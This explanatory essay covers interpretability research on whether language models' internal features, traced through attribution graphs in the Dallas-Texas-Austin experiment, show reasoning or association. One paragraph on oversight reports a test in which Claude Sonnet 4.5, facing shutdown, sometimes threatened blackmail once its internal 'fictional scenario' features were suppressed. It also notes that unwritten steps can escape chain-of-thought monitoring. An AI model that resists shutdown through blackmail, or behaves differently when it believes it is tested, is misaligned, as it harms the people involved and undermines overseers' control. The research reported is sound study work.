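# Do the internal features of language models show reasoning or only association?

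## Language models, features and the question in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers have found patterns in the internal activity of large language models that correspond to concepts a person can name, such as a city, a rhyme or a bug in a program. They call these patterns features. Some features become active while a model is answering a question and represent things that neither the question nor the answer mentions. For example, when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of Anthropic's Claude models activates features that researchers label "Texas" before it produces "Austin".

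Researchers disagree about how to interpret this sequence. Some describe it as a short piece of reasoning, with Texas as an intermediate conclusion. Others hold that the model has learned from its training text which concepts go together, so activity for Dallas triggers activity for Texas, which triggers activity for Austin. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the models work and of the tools researchers use to examine them.

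### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Given a sequence, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In the main phase of training, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text.

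A language model converts tokens into next-token probabilities through a series of layers, often several dozen, that operate in a fixed order. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer writes by computing a new vector from what it reads and adding it to the old one, so the state after the tenth layer is the starting vector plus the contributions of ten layers. The starting vector encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position. By the last layer, a single fixed matrix can turn the vector into scores for every possible next token.

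Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the position of "Jordan", attention brings over the information that the previous token was "Michael", and the model combines this with the current token. The MLP layers then use the combination roughly as a database key and add what the model has stored about the player, including basketball and Chicago. The word "sport" cannot affect this step, because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. Attention later carries "basketball"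 to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

### From neurons to features

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one number. Studying a model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several things that have no apparent connection. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

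On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's possible internal activity, just as north-east is a direction on a map even though it lies along neither axis. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that barely overlap, and any one passage of text involves few concepts, so the concepts seldom interfere with one another. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that researchers treat as representing one concept.

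Researchers can find features without deciding in advance what to look for by training a second, small network, such as a sparse autoencoder, on a language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder represents a vector of that activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, then approximately reconstructs the vector from them. In October 2023 Anthropic reported extracting many interpretable features this way from a one-layer transformer. Within a year its researchers had identified millions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best known, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to images, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present.

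A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model. It leaves open how the model got from one state to the next, and for that purpose researchers use transcoders, networks that imitate what a model's layers compute with sparse features in place of the original neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs from that layer onward. If x is the residual stream at some layer, the activations of the features there are a = JumpReLU(Wx), where W is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

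- the squared difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitated ones, added up over all layers;
- a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features.

More active features would make the imitation more accurate but harder to read. The imitation remains imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder for it, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had already excluded cases where the original model's prediction was wrong or the next token was easy to predict.

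Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, a person or another language model looks for what the passages that activate it most have in common. For features near the output, the tokens they promote also help. *Circuit Tracing* describes automatic labels as a starting point at best and human labels as more reliable, but with millions of features, models do much of the labelling. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reproduces the instruction its researchers gave GPT-5-mini, which was to look at where a unit activates and describe what it fires for in no more than ten words. One resulting label reads "Hesitation markers, notably 'Hmm'". Such a label summarises when a feature is active, which may differ from what the rest of the network uses it for.

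### Tracing and changing the computation

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features promoted which others as the model produced its output for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, so the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Researchers then prune the weak parts and group similar features by hand, so a single box marked "Texas" can stand for several distinct features. The method takes attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information passed between positions but doesn't explain why it went there.

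In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The graph describes an imitation of the model, so they treat it as a source of hypotheses about the model itself. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

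Researchers usually test such a hypothesis with an intervention. They change the original model's internal activity as it runs, by suppressing, adding or swapping features, and observe the effects. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude 3 Sonnet about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for Texas with features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

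### Two-hop questions and unwritten steps

The Dallas prompt is a two-hop question, one whose answer needs two facts joined by an unstated middle item. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives a compact notation. Each fact links one entity to another through a relation r, which one can treat as a function: r(e) = e′. A two-hop question starts from an entity e₀ and asks for

r₁(r₀(e₀)) = e₂.

Here e₀ is Dallas, r₀ is "the state containing", r₁ is "the capital of" and e₂ is Austin. The entity between Dallas and Austin, e₁ = r₀(e₀), is Texas, which is called the bridge entity. Longer chains have several bridge entities.

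The prompt can leave even the relations unstated. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses lists of pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern", in which the second city is the capital of the first city's country. To continue the list correctly after "Oshawa", a model has to output "Ottawa", although the prompt contains neither the word "Canada" nor an instruction to name a capital.

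A correct answer alone does not show that the model used the bridge entity. It may have stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which often appear together in text, or it may have learned the combined relation "capital of the state containing" as a single fact about each city. Researchers call either route a shortcut. *Layer-Order Inversion* treats it as unclear whether models use the bridge entity or a shortcut, so it looks for the bridge entity in their internal activity.

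When a model produces "Austin" as its next token, any step through Texas must happen in the earlier passes through its layers, without being written out. People on both sides of the dispute usually call this kind of computation latent reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives another example. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and a pattern for "spider" becomes active midway through its layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replace that pattern with one for "ant", the model answers 6. Both patterns belong to what Anthropic calls the J-space, the set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words.

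A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Each step becomes part of the model's input, and the model runs through its layers again for every token it writes. A person can read these steps, but they may not match the internal computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal activity well before its text revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. They judged the written reasoning to be genuine on difficult science questions with several steps.

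### The two positions

Much of the public argument about "AI reasoning" concerns these written chains. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's 2026 article *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, suspects that models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He also suspects that the written steps mainly help the model retrieve. Even if he is right, there is still the question of what happens in the layers when a model writes no steps.

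Lindsey and colleagues write that the model performs "genuine two-step reasoning internally" on the Dallas prompt, alongside a shortcut that leads to the same answer. Beckmann and Queloz argue more broadly against the picture of a language model as a vast table of word statistics. In their view, features unite many descriptions of a thing in one representation, learned connections between features amount to a grasp of facts, and a model sometimes replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that covers them all. They add that cruder mechanisms persist alongside the better ones, and that the useful question is which kind performs a given task.

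Bertram Højer of the IT University of Copenhagen takes the opposite view in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025). He describes a language model as a function that maps a limited span of text to probabilities for the next token. Training makes the model reproduce regularities in its data, so where the data contain sound arguments, its outputs will resemble sound arguments. But he argues that nothing in the training objective enforces logical consistency, so the outputs are not guaranteed to be sound. He bases his case on what training rewards and on how models behave when irrelevant details of a problem change, and he does not examine individual features. *TRACE* (2026) holds that these models natively work by association and that words like "therefore" are only probable tokens, but it acknowledges that researchers have found structured intermediate states inside them, including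 signs of planning ahead.

That concession narrows the disagreement considerably. A critic can accept that a Texas feature exists and that the answer depends on it, but still deny that the step from Texas to Austin is an inference. The remaining disagreement is about what kind of step it is and whether it would work for content the model hasn't learned.

### What hangs on the answer

If a model reaches Austin through links that it learned for these particular names, its success is weak evidence that it can handle places and facts it has seldom seen together. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Even moderately sized models solve 60 to 70 per cent of the standard problems. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the structure of the puzzle but disguises its vocabulary. On this version, instruction-tuned models (trained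 to follow requests) solve almost none of the problems, while reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, still solve 20 to 30 per cent. Dependence on familiar words would explain the drop, but it does not easily explain the problems that the reasoning models still solve. The models include OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but they show why a score on familiar material cannot settle whether a model is reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that one wants "the right answer for the right reason", because only then can one trust the system in the next case.

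The other consequence concerns oversight. Developers and auditors can read a model's chain of thought, and some safety plans depend on their doing so. If a model can carry out several steps without writing them down, a reader will miss those steps, whether they count as reasoning or only as association. In one Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active inside it before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

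## The Dallas, Texas, Austin experiment

Lindsey and colleagues began the case studies in their March 2025 paper with the Dallas prompt because it was simple enough that they could try to identify every step in the model's computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The researchers wanted to know whether the model also took these two steps or had memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

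### From 30 million features to a readable diagram

The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features spread across all the model's layers. Ameisen and colleagues, who describe the method in a companion paper, trained it on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 of its features are active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the largest transcoder they trained on their 18-layer test model.

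To study a single prompt, the researchers correct for this gap with error terms and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected copy of the model then gives exactly the same output as Claude 3.5 Haiku on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the copy and the model reach the output by the same mechanism, since the corrections force the outputs to match.

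Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so a person has to sort them.

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features by looking at the passages that activate each one, the tokens it promotes and its place in the graph. They put features with similar roles into groups, which they call supernodes. The main groups for the Dallas prompt, apart from those for the words "Dallas" and "state", were these:

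- **Capital.** Four features respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Others are broader: one responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another to words for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish and Hindi.
- **Texas.** Several features respond to different subjects connected with the state, such as its law and government. None is specific to Dallas or Austin.
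- **Say a capital.** These features promote the names of capitals as the next token. One promotes US state capitals. Another promotes national capitals more strongly, although the passages that activate it most are lists of US states and their capitals.
- **Say Austin.** These features promote the token "Austin". One of them activates on landmarks in central Texas.

The last example shows how much judgement the sorting involves. The researchers put the landmark feature under "say Austin" because "Austin" is the token it promotes most, but someone who looked only at the passages that activate it might have put it in the Texas group. The researchers describe such grouping as subjective and likely to lose information. However, they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

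### The routes to Austin

The finished diagram has two routes that meet. In the first, the Dallas features activate the Texas group, with some help from features for the word "state". In the second, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting directly on the output and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.

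The two routes meet at a "say Austin" feature, which adds input from Texas features to input from "say a capital" features and becomes active only if the total passes its threshold. On this account, the model answers "Austin" because that answer receives input from both routes. Albany, a capital outside Texas, and Houston, a Texas city that is not the capital, would each receive input from only one.

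Two converging routes also appear when a question needs only one fact. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer model. One route led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and the other from features for Jordan to features for basketball. Convergence alone therefore does not show that the Dallas computation has two steps. The Dallas graph is distinctive because it includes the Texas group, which represents something that is not in the prompt and is not the answer.

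The graph also has an arrow straight from Dallas to "say Austin". An arrow in these graphs represents a direct effect, which travels through the residual stream and the attention layers without passing through any other feature. Activity for Dallas therefore gives "say Austin" some support that does not depend on Texas. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the coherent feedforward loop, a common motif in biology in which one element affects another both directly and through a third, with both effects pushing in the same direction.

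The researchers base their claim that "genuine two-step reasoning" coexists with "shortcut" reasoning on the path through Texas and the direct arrow. They had asked whether the model takes two steps or produces a memorised completion, and they found evidence of both. In that context, "genuine" means that the answer depends on an intermediate step through Texas, which is a weaker claim than saying that the step meets every standard philosophers might set for an inference.

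They give no figure for how much each route contributes to the 98 per cent. They also do not treat the mixture as unusual, since almost every prompt they investigated had several routes running in parallel, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing.

### Suppressing parts of the graph

The researchers next tested the graph's main connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set the features in one group at a time to minus two times their normal activations and measured the effects on the other groups and on the answer.

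When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, activity fell in both the Texas group and the "say Austin" group, while the "say a capital" group was largely unaffected. The model no longer favoured Austin but still answered with state capitals, with 34 per cent for Albany and 33 per cent for Sacramento. It seems to have lost the information about which state the question concerned while keeping the request for a capital.

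Suppressing the "capital" features reduced activity in the "say a capital" group and then in "say Austin", but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model continued the sentence with words that were not names of capitals.

These results suggest that the model represents the place separately from what is being asked about it, more than that it stored the whole sentence as a unit and produced its ending. If it had stored the sentence that way, there would be no obvious reason for suppressing Dallas to make it name the capital of New York.

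But some of the agreement between these tests and the graph is automatic. A feature in this kind of transcoder writes to many layers, so the researchers have to choose a layer at which the intervention ends. They hold the MLP outputs up to that layer at values calculated beforehand, and they keep the attention patterns fixed. Within that range, changing one feature can therefore affect others only directly. The graph's arrows already describe these direct effects, so any measurement there will agree with the graph.

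Ameisen and colleagues explain the consequence with a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. If researchers suppress A, they get the fall in B "for free", so the informative test is whether C and the token also change. In the Dallas chain, the fall in Texas activity is the first link and is therefore weak evidence. The fall in "say Austin" is more informative if those features lie beyond the layer where the intervention ends. The change in the answer is the most informative result, and Lindsey and colleagues also treat effects on the output as the most important validation.

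Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values, rather than to zero, to change the output meaningfully. They suspect this is because their interventions capture the underlying mechanisms incompletely, and they describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. A feature set to minus two times its normal value pushes against whatever it usually promotes. The suppression tests therefore show which later steps are sensitive to the Dallas features, but not how the model would behave if it merely lacked them.

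### Replacing Texas with other places

If the answer depends on an intermediate Texas step, replacing the Texas features with those of another state should change the answer to that state's capital. To find replacement features, Lindsey and colleagues changed Dallas to Oakland in the sentence and ran the model again. The new graph had the same shape, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin".

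When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features on the Dallas prompt, the answer changed to Sacramento. They repeated the procedure with features from four other prompts, including two about places outside the United States and one about a former empire. In every case, they set the Texas features to minus two times their normal value.

| Source of the new features | Replacement for Texas | Injection strength | New answer | Probability |
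|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| The state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| The province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| The country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| The empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The researchers injected the features for California without the "say Sacramento" group, and the rest of the network produced the name of the state's capital, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence that the later part of the computation uses whichever place's features replace those for Texas, at least for these five replacements.

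The two US states needed much weaker injections than the other three places. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places that are not US states may "fit" less naturally into the mechanisms active on the original prompt. This is plausible because the prompt asks about a "state", and features for that word stay active during the swap. They may promote US states over provinces, countries and empires. Or the model may handle US state capitals with somewhat different machinery. The swaps do not distinguish between these explanations, so it remains unclear how general the operation is.

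The direct shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" also complicates the interpretation. The researchers left the Dallas features alone during the swap to California, so the shortcut should still have given Austin some support, yet Sacramento received 97 per cent of the probability. For the swap to Georgia, Lindsey and colleagues list Sacramento and Albany as the next most likely answers after Atlanta, at 2 per cent each, and Austin is not among the top five.

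The Texas features normally promote Austin, so setting them to minus two times their usual value pushes against it. The swap therefore adds support for a new answer and opposition to the old one at the same time. Together these changes can outweigh the direct link from Dallas to Austin, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that link contributes when nobody intervenes, so the link may still matter.

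The swaps are strong evidence that the Texas features influence the answer, but learned links from each place to its capital could produce the same five results.

### The limits of the evidence

The Dallas case is one of the roughly a quarter of prompts for which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues call their published examples a biased sample and describe them as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a particular context. The Dallas experiment does not show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku takes an intermediate step in answering two-hop questions.

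Lindsey and colleagues report that the method tends to fail on long prompts, long internal chains of reasoning and prompts about obscure entities. The last limitation makes it harder to tell reasoning from association. Obscure entities would make a good test, because the model is less likely to have learned a direct link between the first item and the answer. But the transcoder is also less likely to have learned features for them, and error terms then dominate the graph.

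Error terms contribute significantly even to the successful graphs. An error term has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace what caused it or say what it represents. Some of the support for "Austin" may therefore come from parts of the computation that the graph leaves out.

The graph also does not explain attention, so it does not show why the model retrieved information about Dallas at the end of the prompt. For some prompts, this leaves out the interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the model's answer, "B", back to features at the correct option, but it did not explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They say they focused on case studies where attention was less central.

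The arrow from Dallas to Texas may also simplify a messier process. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct continuation is "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder, which they also used for the Dallas prompt, hid this exchange by combining the repeated Copenhagen features into features at the first layer. If something similar happens with Dallas and Texas, the city and the state would build up together, rather than one step finishing before the next begins.

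Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions across 20 prompts. They compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. In a separate test, they disturbed the 18-layer model and its copy in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

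The researchers describe the validation in their case studies as "very coarse". They usually change whole groups of features, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and use the layer at which the intervention has the largest effect. These tests support the broad outline of the Dallas graph, especially where the answer changes as predicted, but they give much less support to the exact strength or order of its connections.

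### The same prompt on open models

Outside researchers cannot run these interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights, but they can trace the same prompt in models whose weights are public. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a software library for producing attribution graphs on popular open-weight models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs.

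Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* includes a graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind. This extends the tracing method to another developer's model and lets anyone inspect the features. A graph alone is a hypothesis about the model, so it is weaker evidence than the Claude experiment, in which researchers also suppressed and swapped features.

The details of the Gemma and Claude graphs are also hard to compare directly. The Gemma graph uses a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths than a cross-layer transcoder does. When Ameisen and colleagues applied both methods to the same capital-city analogy in their test model, the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. A longer path in the Gemma graph would therefore not show that Gemma takes more steps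 than Claude.

The strongest evidence about this prompt is still the set of interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They show that the model has an internal state that responds to Dallas, and that when researchers replace this state with one from a prompt about another city, the answer changes to the corresponding capital.

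## What it means to say a model only tracks associations

People who say that a language model "only tracks associations" may mean any of three things. The first is that the model follows statistics on which words occur together or, in the extreme case, looks up stored answers. The second is that it has learned links between concepts, and activity for one concept spreads to the next. The third is that its links connect items without marking which item plays which role, so nothing inside the model separates "Audrey wronged Max" from "Max wronged Audrey". A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The Dallas interventions are evidence against the claim about words, closely fit the claim about concepts, and provide almost no evidence on the claim about roles.

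### Word counts and tables of answers

The plainest model of word statistics is an n-gram model, which counts how often each sequence of n words occurs in a body of text. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of counting how often "dog" rather than "cat" comes after "The best pet is a". The model estimates the probability of a next word w as

P(w | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) = count(w₁ … wₙ₋₁ w) / count(w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

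An n-gram model would do poorly on the Dallas prompt. If n is large enough to cover the whole prompt, both counts will be zero unless someone has already written that exact sentence. If n is 4, the model predicts the next word from only "containing Dallas is", which leaves out the word "capital". People who compare language models to n-gram models usually mean something far larger and more flexible that still matches surface patterns.

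The extreme case is a machine that only looks up complete answers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical one, now known as Blockhead, which seems intelligent because its memory holds a suitable reply to every input it could receive. Because Blockhead doesn't work anything out, its good answers cannot show that it reasons, and a critic can ask why a language model's good answers should show that the model does.

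No real model could be a complete Blockhead, with a stored answer for every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different ten-token prompts, and a model has only billions or perhaps trillions of weights. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and a model could still have stored the answers to the comparatively few questions that people ask often. These might include the question of what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, so the number of possible prompts doesn't show whether a model memorized that answer.

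Swapping the Texas features for California features gives stronger evidence against a table of stored endings. The prompt didn't change, so an ending stored for it shouldn't have changed either, but the answer became Sacramento. One could object that the swap sent the model to a different row of the table, the one for Oakland. That objection is harder to sustain for the Byzantine Empire features, which produced "Constantinople" in a sentence about a state containing Dallas. It also doesn't explain the results of suppressing the Dallas features.

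This evidence concerns one prompt. Beckmann and Queloz cite research in which models reproduced fragments of training text word for word, learned n-gram statistics and relied on shallow correlations. They place these behaviors at the lower levels of a hierarchy of mechanisms. The direct arrow from Dallas to "say Austin" may belong near the bottom of that hierarchy.

### Links between concepts

The word "association" has a more exact meaning in philosophy and psychology. Mandelbaum and Millière (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, define an association by its effects. Salt and pepper are associated in someone's mind if activating either concept reliably activates the other without help from a further mental state, such as a rule for passing from one to the other. In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of the link depends on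 how often the person has encountered the two together.

Psychologists built a theory of memory on links of this kind. Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus published a version in 1975 that extended earlier work by Ross Quillian. In their version, concepts are nodes in a network. Reading a word activates its node, and the activation spreads along the links. Koriat (1981) describes the usual assumption that activation weakens gradually with distance from the original concept. Quillian had treated a search of memory as activation spreading from two or more concepts until the activations meet.

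Activation from two sources may add up where it meets. Sungaila derived this hypothesis from Collins and Loftus in the thesis *Interaction of Dual Primes in Lexical Decision* and tested it by showing people two words at once before a target word. The same idea may explain why hints help. According to *Associative Theories of Long-Term Memory*, a UNCW psychology course outline, a hint gives the answer a second source of activation and so raises its total.

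A simple sum with invented numbers shows how much of the Dallas result this theory can reproduce. Suppose active Texas features add 2 to the score of every Texas city, including Austin and Houston, and the "say a capital" features add 2 to the score of every capital, including Austin and Sacramento. California features add 2 to Sacramento's score.

| Active features | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
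|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and "say a capital" | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| California and "say a capital" | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| "Say a capital" alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Austin has the highest score, 4. When California replaces Texas, Sacramento has the highest score, also 4. A language model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If these were the only three candidates, Austin's probability in the first case would be e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e²), or 79 per cent. With no place active, Austin and Sacramento would tie at 47 per cent each. Similarly, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model favoured two state capitals almost equally.

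The sum consists of a few learned links and some addition. Nothing in it represents what a capital is, and no step applies a rule. Someone who believes only in linked concepts would therefore predict exactly what the swap shows, even though the swap is good evidence against a stored sentence. The sum also needs a separate link between each state and its capital, and it cannot handle a state whose link is missing.

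Associationist theory does not fit the model perfectly. Classical associations run in both directions, other things being equal, so pepper should bring salt to mind about as well as salt brings pepper. The arrows in an attribution graph run only towards the output, so Texas features can promote "Austin" without Austin features promoting "Texas". Current associationist theories do allow for inhibition, in which activity for one thing reduces activity for another, as happens with negative weights in a neural network.

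### From "lion" to "stripes"

The path through Texas has a close parallel in human memory. In 1986 David Balota and Robert Lorch reported that people read the word "stripes" aloud sooner if they had just seen "lion" than if they had just seen an unrelated word. Lions and stripes are only weakly related, but both are strongly linked to tigers. Psychologists call this mediated priming. The entry *mediated priming effect* in Loterre, a terminology database, defines it as priming between words that have no direct semantic relation but share an associate.

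Balota and Lorch found no such effect when people had to decide whether a string of letters was a word. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, examined a possible reason. People doing this task may check whether the target is related to the word before it and lean towards answering "not a word" if they see no relation. The link between "lion" and "stripes" is subtle, so the check would slow them down and hide any help from spreading activation. McNamara and Altarriba removed directly related pairs such as "lion" and "tiger" in one experiment, and used a task that discouraged checking in another. Mediated priming appeared in both experiments and was smaller than direct priming, as one would expect if activation weakens with distance. McNamara later reported a small effect across two unstated words, from "mane" to "stripes".

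Few people would call this reasoning. Someone who reads "lion" draws no conclusion, and the obvious one, that lions have stripes, would be false. Activation still reaches "stripes" because it follows the links whether or not the result is true of lions. In the Dallas case the unstated middle item leads to a correct answer, but in the toy sum that answer is correct because the second source of activation favours capitals over everything else connected with Texas.

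Psychologists also debated shortcuts. In 1992, Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed that "lion" and "stripes" have a direct link, too weak to appear when researchers ask people for the first word that comes to mind. If so, the experimental results can be explained without a step through "tiger". This is easier to test in language models, because researchers can suppress or replace the middle item but can't remove "tiger" from a person's memory. The effects also differ in size. Mediated priming changes reading times by a few hundredths of a second, while the Texas features can determine which answer the model gives.

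According to Mandelbaum and Millière, another mark of an association is that argument does not remove it. Telling someone that salt has nothing to do with pepper leaves the link intact, and so would offering them $50,000 to drop it. On the traditional account, only suitable further experience weakens an association, such as repeatedly meeting one item without the other. One could test a language model for this by adding a sentence to the Dallas prompt saying that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, then checking whether the model answers "Houston". Even if it did, some doubt would remain, since the new sentence might simply add 3 to Houston's score and bring it to 5.

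### MLP layers as stores of links

The comparison with memory is more than a figure of speech, because much of a transformer's machinery has the form of a store of learned links. In a simple MLP, each neuron has one set of weights for reading the residual stream and another for writing to it. If x is the vector at some position, the layer adds

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ,

where kᵢ is the reading vector of neuron i, vᵢ is its writing vector, bᵢ is a constant, and f turns negative numbers into zero or something close to it. Researchers call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The neuron compares its key with the current state. If the match is good enough, it adds its value to the state, in proportion to the match.

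For the sentence about Michael Jordan in Nanda's commentary, a single neuron could have a key that gives 1 for "the previous token was Michael" and 1 for "the current token is Jordan", with a constant of −1.5 added. If both hold, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron writes its value, which might be the direction for basketball. If only one holds, the sum is −0.5 and it writes nothing. Real models spread such links over many neurons because of superposition. A transcoder is meant to separate them again, with the rows of its matrix W serving as keys.

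This sort of link connects a pattern to some content, and the neuron does not derive the content from anything. To that extent, the claim about linked concepts is true of a large part of the model. But the imagined neuron responds to a combination, which a link from "Jordan" alone could not do. Associationists can answer that "Michael followed by Jordan" is itself a single unit. Mandelbaum and Millière report a theory that John Pearce proposed in 1987, in which an animal represents a whole configuration of stimuli as a unit and then associates the unit with an outcome.

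Lookups can also form chains. Later layers compare their keys with a state that includes the values earlier layers wrote, so one lookup can supply Texas and a later one can use Texas and the request for a capital to supply Austin. Described this way, the two-step and associative readings of the Dallas graph involve the same events. The disagreement is about what to call a chain in which each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

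### Links that carry no roles

Philosophers who reject associationism usually focus on structure. An association is a causal relation between two mental representations, while a thought such as "birds fly" attributes flying to birds. The idea of birds may reliably bring the idea of flying to someone's mind without that person ever having thought that birds fly. Mandelbaum and Millière call this the problem of predication and trace its first major discussion to Kant. The example of Audrey and Max raises a related objection. Someone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey. The two thoughts have very different consequences, but an unordered bundle of "Audrey", "Max" and "wronged" is the same for both.

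The difficulty is easy to see in questions with two relations, such as "the mother of Ann's husband" and "the husband of Ann's mother". These contain the same words in a different order, but the first refers to Ann's mother-in-law and the second to her father or stepfather. In the notation for two-hop questions, with m for "mother of" and h for "husband of", they are m(h(Ann)) and h(m(Ann)). Suppose a system scores each candidate answer by adding up the contributions of the active items, as the toy sum does. The items are the same for both questions, so every candidate gets the same score in both, and the system must answer at least one of them wrongly. More training cannot help, because the two totals are equal whatever the link strengths are.

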